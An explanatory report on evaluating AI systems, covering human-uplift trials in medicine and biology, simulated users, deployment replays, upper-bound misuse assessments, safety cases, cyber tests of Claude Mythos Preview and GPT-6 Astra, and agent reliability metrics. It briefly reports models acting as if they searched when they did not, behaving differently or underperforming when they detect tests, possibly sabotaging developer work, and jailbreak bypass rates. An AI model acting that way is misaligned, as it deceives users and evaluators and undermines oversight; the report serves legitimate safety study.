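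These effects also narrowed the gap between the two models. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. Someone choosing between the models by their solo scores would have greatly overestimated the stronger model's advantage for these users.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In both of those studies, the task was to give an answer on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with almost no laboratory experience do physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Researchers call this benefit "uplift", and it matters for biosecurity because a model might help an amateur acquire dangerous skills.

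The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 to use the internet only. They turned off the models' safety filters. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got no instructions for these tasks and had to work out which materials they needed.

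Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The results for individual steps are more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps.

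Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet only, about 28% would complete it with models, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data are therefore compatible with a small loss, no effect or a large gain. This analysis is also weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people finished.

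The trial does not show that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. Even a perfect written explanation may not be enough for someone who has never kept cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photo for one to analyse. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, at least in reply to these novices' questions.

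The trial's results also do not set an upper limit on what an expert could get from the same models. An expert would ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers, and could connect the models to specialised software. The participants had four hours of training in using models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, which assessors of dangerous capabilities usually want.

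In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift from models of the same period on biology tasks done on a computer. They estimate that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

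The models often scored higher without the novices. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Novices using models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone, but some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have helped them. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice tests, and some participants had tested models before, so they may not represent novices in general.

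Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes relied on the models too little. That fits the medical trial, where correct suggestions did not reach the final answer. If so, the uplift they measured could grow without any improvement in the models, as people learn when to accept an answer.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second model play the user, as Laban and Hayashi did in their experiments with split instructions. Bean and colleagues tested this shortcut by repeating their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none. Their success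 at naming relevant conditions in a given scenario did not predict people's success in it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave too much information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

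That index averages six components, and only one of them measures whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people. Some simulators did quite well on this component. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, but when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points. The rates for different groups of people differed by 8.1 points. A simulator can write unlike a person and still give a usable estimate of the success rate on tasks like these, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users generally make agents look too successful.

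*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated customers made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers matched real customers least well when those customers spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English, so a test that relied on simulation could miss problems that affect those groups. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated conversations with a company's real customer-service traffic and found that the simulated ones were substantially longer.

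Training a simulator on real conversations can make its simulated users more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, reports that more realistic users of this kind substantially lowered assistants' measured performance. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their data and tested it on new questions. For GPT-4o, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63. For Llama-3.1-8b, it rose from 0.39 to 0.65, but the model's solo score already had a correlation of 0.61 with real accuracy, so the simulated conversations added little. Simulated users are useful for finding failures cheaply, but a developer who wants to quote a success rate should first check the simulator against real people on the same kind of task.

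### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can use real inputs without recruiting anyone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and uses another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, each kind of input appears about as often as it does in those users' conversations, so nobody has to estimate the weights in the typical-input formula separately. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says it has started using the method alongside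 its other checks.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared their method's forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would go up or down 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Difficult prompts can reveal how a model fails under pressure, but they were little better than chance at predicting whether ordinary users would see more failures.

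Forecasts of the exact rates were less accurate, usually within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test setup and the real product, and say they have since addressed those differences.

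Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, replays should reflect its default behaviour more accurately.

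Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour rather than success. A developer could also grade replayed replies for success, but real conversations have no reference answers, and it is often unclear what the user wanted. Replays also stop after one reply, so they would have shown whether a model suggested gallstones but not whether the patient believed it.

A sample of conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. And the users in the sample were writing to an older model. If the new one can do more, people may ask it for things that nobody tried before.

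### Newer models and more experienced users

The medical trial used models from 2024, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. A search found no repeats of either trial with models from 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would simply widen.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) reports a newer Google trial in which 802 US adults used chatbots designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some chatbots followed a structured process to gather details and draw up questions for the doctor, while a control chatbot used the same model with minimal instructions. The structured versions helped more, but the study does not compare users' results with what the model would have scored alone.

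ChatGPT Health, a newer product, also did badly in a test without users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The researchers wrote those cases, so users' incomplete descriptions can't explain the errors. Part of the problem with medical advice may therefore lie in the models themselves. GPT-4o's score of 64.7% for the course of action when tested without users had already suggested this.

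Trials like these test people at one stage of learning to use a model. Bean and colleagues' participants handled only two scenarios each, too few to learn much from their mistakes. Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks, during which they became less convinced that the models were helping them. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Practice may therefore not be enough unless people also find out which of their questions work. Neither trial shows how users with years of experience would do.

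The participants may also differ from a product's actual users. The medical trial used healthy volunteers who read about someone else's symptoms. A person who is ill may be frightened and describe their symptoms badly, but they can also check whether their neck is stiff when the chatbot asks, and they have a much stronger reason to get the answer right. These differences could raise or lower the success rate, so the trial's 43% is not a reliable estimate of how often real patients with a chatbot choose the right care.

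## Why do assessments of dangerous capabilities seek an upper bound?

Most people who ask a chatbot about chemistry or network security mean no harm, so average performance in their conversations is a poor guide to what the rare malicious user could get from the model. Safety evaluators therefore look for an upper bound, a level of performance the model won't exceed under any permitted conditions. If they could establish one that covered everything a malicious user might do, they wouldn't need to predict what such users will type.

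Companies use such findings to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards required for a model beyond each one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. Otherwise, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

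### Why the misuser's best result matters

Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the input. Suppose that one conversation in a million comes from a person who wants to build a weapon, and that the model gives this person everything they need in response to an unusual prompt. A typical-input score would give that conversation only a millionth of the weight, so it would hardly differ from the score of a harmless model. The danger from the weapon does not depend on how many other conversations are harmless.

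A misuser can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Someone breaking into a network can discard the failed attempts and use the one that works, whereas a company couldn't use invoicing software that fails 70% of the time.

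The formula overstates the chance of success if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the model always succeeds against 30% of networks and never against the rest. Three attempts on one network still give a 30% chance, and an attacker has to try three different networks to get 66%. Failures can also alert a network's defenders. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of locking the attacker out permanently, the chance of success within three attempts falls from 66% to 44%.

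The misuser also has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. That is easy with an attack on software, which either gives the attacker control or doesn't. A laboratory procedure may take weeks to check, and a novice may not be able to tell whether a failure came from the instructions or from their own technique. Repeated attempts are therefore probably more useful for hacking than for biology.

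Methods of using a model improve after its release, even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games by changing two settings in the harness. Because methods improve, Anthropic asked whether a model would stay below a threshold unless "widely accessible" techniques improved surprisingly fast. It defined these as available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also planned to consider new tests once six months' worth of better methods had accumulated, using calendar time because it could not measure how much the methods had improved.

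A developer that hosts its own model can respond to new methods by blocking a successful prompt, retraining its filters or withdrawing the model. It can't do any of this to copies of the weights on other people's computers. Anthropic noted that tests of a model's safeguards might be impossible to pass if the developer releases the weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards through fine-tuning. If a model's weights are released or stolen, an upper bound on its capabilities has to hold against any method people invent while copies still exist.

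Finally, missing a dangerous ability usually costs more than overstating one. Let q be the probability that the model has the ability, L the loss if the developer leaves it unguarded, and C the cost of guarding it. If the precautions would prevent the loss, they are worth taking when

q × L > C, or q > C / L

If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of the precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. Navaie (2026) argues similarly in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible its failure would be. Navaie cites aircraft designers, who aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the failure records to set such a target for AI.

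Overstating an ability also has drawbacks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might slow or stop legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. If a developer overestimates what attackers could do with a useful model and defenders lose access to it as a result, the precaution may leave some systems less secure.

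### Why a failed search proves little

An evaluator who wants to show that a model can do something needs one set of permitted conditions under which it succeeds. To show that it can't, the evaluator would have to rule out success under all of them. If T is the set of conditions the evaluator has tried, then

max A(c) over T ≤ max A(c) over all permitted conditions

The left-hand side is only a lower bound on the right-hand side, which is the best-case score. This holds for true success rates, but not for test scores inflated by luck. Navaie calls safety an "evidence-of-absence problem" and argues that no finite set of tests can solve it completely, because the possible inputs to a capable model are effectively unlimited.

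Repeated failures do limit the success rate under the conditions tried. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is 26% for 10 failed trials and 0.3% for 1,000. When the number of trials, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

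A 3% limit gives little reassurance when a misuser can also make 100 attempts, because at that rate the misuser would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who relies on this calculation alone would need about 5,840 failures in a row, more than 50 times the misuser's number of attempts, to be 95% confident that the misuser has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding.

Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested. The model failed all 20 of Jo's trials on the bare car-wash question, which puts its success rate on that input below 14% with 95% confidence. Adding a few lines of general instructions raised the success rate to 85%, so the 14% limit, though valid for the bare question, was not an upper bound on what the model could do.

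Testing many prompts once each is not enough either. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 works every time and the others never work. An evaluator who tries 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. The evaluator would be right to infer that the average prompt rarely works, but a misuser who finds a working prompt, or reads about it online, will succeed every time.

Navaie warns that a model may also perform below its ability when it detects a test. Its failures would then be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

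### Skilled elicitation, margins and forecasts

Evaluators can't test everything, so they try to search for dangerous capabilities at least as well as someone misusing the model would. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required tests on versions of a model without safety training, assuming that attackers might bypass the training or steal the weights. At minimum, its researchers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to consider what attackers could gain from expert prompts and from software that helps the model work through a task.

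These requirements are only useful if evaluators meet them. Anthropic's online policy history (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it was unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation.

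Evaluators can leave a safety margin for abilities their search missed by testing for a level of ability below the dangerous one. A model that fails the easier test is probably well short of the dangerous level. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would count a model as below that threshold if it couldn't independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

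Deciding how large a margin should be is harder. Anthropic once specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. It dropped both rules in 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support confident predictions about the right buffer. Anthropic also acknowledges on its website that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

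Evaluators can also forecast how much a model's results will improve before the next round of tests. In 2025, Anthropic required informal estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would then do on the same tasks. These estimates could easily be too low. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the cyber capabilities of AI were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then substantially exceeded even that trend. Over six months, the first rate implies growth by a factor of 1.7 and the second by 2.4. These figures show how quickly experts have had to revise their forecasts, though they don't measure how much an existing model gains from better elicitation, because most of the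 growth comes from new models.

### Inability arguments

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The argument makes claims and explains why the evidence, such as test results, supports them. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations.

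An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, whose central claim is that the model can't do a particular harmful thing. For example, a developer might argue that its model could not take over a company's network for someone with no hacking skills:

1. To take over the network, the model would have to complete certain steps.
2. The developer's tests include those steps or easier versions of them.
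3. The testers gave the model at least as much help as such a person could.
4. The model failed the tests by a wide margin.
5. Methods available to such people won't improve enough to close the margin before the next tests.

The test results directly support only the fourth statement. A critic who knows another way into the network could reject the first, and one who knows a better harness could reject the third. Setting out the argument this way at least lets critics see what to check.

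The argument that a model can't do a harmful task is stronger if the model fails tests that are easier than the task. A model that can't break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a defended one. But if the model starts passing the easier tests, the argument no longer holds, even though the model may still be unable to do the harmful task. The developer then has to build harder tests, rely on safeguards or admit that it can't rule the ability out.

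Lee and colleagues explain why a safety case for AI goes out of date faster than one for a railway. Engineers design a railway to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. A model's behaviour can also change with its prompts, further training or the software around it. An organisation that builds on another company's model may not control when that company updates it.

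In its current policy, Anthropic discusses the risk that a highly trusted AI system sabotages important work. It writes that an early safety case may rely heavily on what the system can't do. As inability becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects developers to rely less on it and more on monitoring, limits on the system's access and evidence about what the system is inclined to do.

### Whose resources should evaluators match?

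An upper bound needs a list of permitted conditions, and in a misuse assessment that list depends on who might misuse the model. The policies and tests below assume different people with different resources. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one of these tests.

| Policy or test | Assumed misuser | Assumed help for the model |
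|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Realistic attackers" with moderate resources | Expert prompts, fine-tuning, supporting software and no safety training |
| Anthropic, 2026, known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | No fixed elicitation method |
| Anthropic, 2026, novel chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programmes | No fixed elicitation method |
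| OpenAI, Critical cyber threshold | Someone who may supply only a high-level goal | The right tools and access, but nobody guiding each step |
| AI Security Institute, April 2026 | Someone who can direct the model and give it access to a network | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |

These differences can change whether a model is judged dangerous. A model might give a student too little help to make a weapon but let a well-funded laboratory do without a rare specialist. It would then be below the first of Anthropic's current weapons thresholds and above the second. A finding that a model is not dangerous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which users it covers.

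The OpenAI threshold describes how independently the model works, not how skilled its user is. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because a model that needs no guidance would be as useful to a beginner as to an expert. But a model that needs a little expert help could fall below the threshold and still make the expert far more dangerous.

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed techniques that its researchers had to use or consider. The current version instead calls for a "strong argument" that misuse won't become significantly more likely through the company's products or stolen weights, and it does not prescribe how to elicit a model's abilities. This lets evaluators adopt new methods without waiting for a new policy, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the evaluators have done enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and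 it recommends that third parties eventually judge these arguments.

OpenAI's approach may also change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its Critical threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

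Whether a model with a 30% success rate counts as able to do a task depends on the permitted conditions. If they allow one attempt and the threshold is 90%, the model falls far short. If they allow ten independent attempts and the attacker can see which one worked, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, which passes. The second case is closer to the situation of an attacker whom nobody is trying to stop.

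Ten attempts also leave the true success rate very uncertain. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in three attempts could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 96%, and the 66% is only a central estimate.

The result is a lower bound on what Mythos Preview could do in this simulation. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to get further with a larger budget. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders would need to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. If he is right, a claim about what a model can't do to a network should state a token budget, because an attacker with more money may get further with the same model.

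However, the result may overstate how well the model would attack real companies. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. The Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

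Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The institute warned that this failure does not show the model is unable to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary computer systems.

A month later, a newer version of the model finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic had changed the model, so better elicitation can't explain the improvement. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could also be chance, since a difference at least that large would occur more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The success on "Cooling Tower" matters more for safety assessments, because a developer who had relied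 on the April failure to argue that Mythos models couldn't complete such an attack would have had to withdraw the argument in May.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In less than a month, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out a dangerous ability to declaring that a model had it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

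A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI did not claim in its August announcement that Astra could do either. But the preliminary results were strong enough that OpenAI could no longer defend an upper bound below the Critical level. In response, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI had also strengthened safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

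On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. This was a claim that the model could do something, so it needed examples of success. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws.

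The most direct evidence came from expert-led tests on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also found several flaws in the operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

These examples are strong evidence that Astra can build attacks of this kind, but weaker evidence that it meets two other parts of the definition. The threshold refers to "many" systems, while the published examples cover only a few. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts in these tests guided Astra. OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it hasn't published, since releasing details of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous.

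OpenAI's precautions in August look justified in hindsight, because later tests confirmed its concern. But this is only one case, and estimating how often a "cannot rule out" finding is a false alarm would require a record of many such findings, including those that led to unnecessary restrictions.

Once OpenAI had concluded that the model could build these attacks, it could no longer argue that the weights were safe because the model lacked the ability. It had to argue instead that attackers couldn't get this help from the product. The published benchmark results came from a special access programme for cybersecurity work, not from the version most customers would use. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (*Safety overview*, 2026).

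Repeated attempts are a problem for safeguards too. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried eight different prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding refusal, the chance that at least one worked would be 51%. The real chance could be much lower, because similar prompts tend to fail together, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. But a refusal rate alone doesn't set an upper bound on what a persistent attacker can get from the product.

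### Objections to the best-case standard

When evaluators look for an upper bound, they should do to a model only what a misuser could realistically do. Without this limit, any model could seem dangerous. An evaluator could, for instance, fine-tune a harmless model on a complete weapons manual until it repeats the instructions, but someone who already has the manual gains nothing from hearing it repeated.

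Evaluators can exclude such cases by measuring how much the model adds to what a misuser could do without it. In 2025, Anthropic required tests of its safeguards to consider whether a model greatly increased people's ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". For novel weapons, its current policy uses a baseline in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from calling its model safe merely because competitors have released equally dangerous ones. Some cases remain difficult, such as a model that becomes dangerous only after someone fine-tunes it on thousands of public scientific papers. The papers were already available, but perhaps few people could have used them.

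Another objection is that real attackers are much less capable than professional evaluators, so an upper bound can greatly overstate what the average misuser will achieve. The biology trial with novices supports this, because access to models with safety filters off did not help more people finish the core tasks.

A safety assessment has to consider the most successful misuser, not only the average one. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Some misusers may also have more time than the evaluators. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, evaluators would ideally finish testing and reach a decision in about a month. One skilled person can also publish a method for others to copy. These arguments are weaker for tasks that require laboratory skill or rare materials, which a good prompt does not supply.

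A high best-case score doesn't predict how much harm people will do with a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the view that releasing such a model quickly leads to disaster. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't carry out serious attacks, because safeguards, a lack of skilled attackers or a delay before attacks become public could also explain why none followed.

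The hardest objection to capability testing is that no set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. Defenders can accept this and still argue that tests are useful. Navaie compares them to clinical trials, which can't cover every patient but make claims about a drug more reliable and easier to challenge. A claim that a model is safe deserves more confidence if determined attempts to prove it wrong have failed.

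Treating a threshold as crossed whenever the evidence can't rule it out is cautious, but it becomes less informative as models improve. If a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability in any of its new models, this approach no longer helps it decide which ones need the strictest safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but reported that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that its safety argument would not depend only on the model lacking the ability.

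## Why do claims about product reliability need typical cases?

An attacker can keep the one attempt in ten that works, but a company that uses the same model to process invoices depends on all ten results. The company needs to know how often the model succeeds on the company's own invoices, with requests worded the way its staff word them, and one success under expert conditions isn't enough to estimate that rate.

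How often is often enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose each correctly processed invoice saves the company v, each mistake costs it d, and the model's success rate is s. Using the model pays when

s × v > (1 − s) × d, or s > d / (v + d)

If a correct invoice saves $1 and a mistake costs $9, a model saves money only if it gets more than 90% of invoices right. The invented model scored 95% with an expert template and 38% on its users' own wordings. A buyer who relied on the 95% would expect to gain 50 cents per invoice, but would lose about $5.20 per invoice if its staff wrote their requests as those users did.

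### What a reliability claim has to specify

A claim such as "95% accurate" leaves out most of what a buyer needs. A more useful one, for an invented product, might read as follows:

"On invoices our customers submitted in September 2026, the product filled in every field correctly 96% of the time. On 88% of invoices, it did so in all five runs. One invoice in 4,000 led to a wrong payment of more than $1,000. The success rate was 81% on handwritten invoices."

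The first sentence specifies the input distribution (how often each kind of input occurs) by identifying whose invoices were used and when they arrived. It also defines success. If the seller had counted an invoice as correct when 90% of its fields were right, the same product would have scored higher. The buyer still has to choose a threshold, because 96% may be enough for a first draft but too low for automatic payments.

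The figure for five runs shows whether the product handles an invoice the same way each time. The figure for wrong payments separates expensive mistakes from trivial ones, such as a misspelt street name.

The last sentence is needed because an average can hide a group that gets much worse results. If a product succeeds on 97% of requests from nine-tenths of its users and 77% of requests from the rest, its average is 95%. A buyer whose customers mostly belong to the smaller group should expect a rate closer to 77%. The groups can be kinds of document, as here, or kinds of people, such as speakers of different dialects.

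### Succeeding on every run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early measure of consistency for agents. In the benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, using tools to look up and change records while following the company's rules. A second model plays the customer. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

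Yao and colleagues ran the tasks repeatedly and asked how likely the agent was to succeed every time. If p(t) is its chance of success on task t, then

pass^k = average of p(t)^k over all tasks

This is the reverse of the attacker's calculation, where one success in k attempts is enough. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 0.4% chance of succeeding all eight times.

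An evaluator can estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, c of them successful, by taking every possible group of k runs and counting the share in which all succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25% on the shop tasks. That model is now obsolete, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a study of training more reliable agents, applies it to τ-bench and to τ-trait, an extension with 218 tasks and a wider range of simulated customers.

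The number of failures a buyer with thousands of customers should expect depends only on the agent's average success rate, so a high pass^k is not quite what that buyer needs most. Consistency is still useful, because if an agent always solves the same half of its tasks, the company can find out which ones and give the rest to its staff. This won't work if the agent solves every task half the time. Inconsistency can also be unfair, since two customers with identical requests may get different decisions.

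### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that it has not. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into 12 measures. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

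The models attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files. Rabanser and colleagues left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Low consistency of outcomes in all models |
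| Robustness | How much accuracy survived tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but sensitivity to wording varied widely |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate and was higher for its successes than its failures | A better match in recent models, but on GAIA little progress in telling successes from failures |
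| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common kind |

The measure of consistent outcomes shows how these scores work. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its score on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

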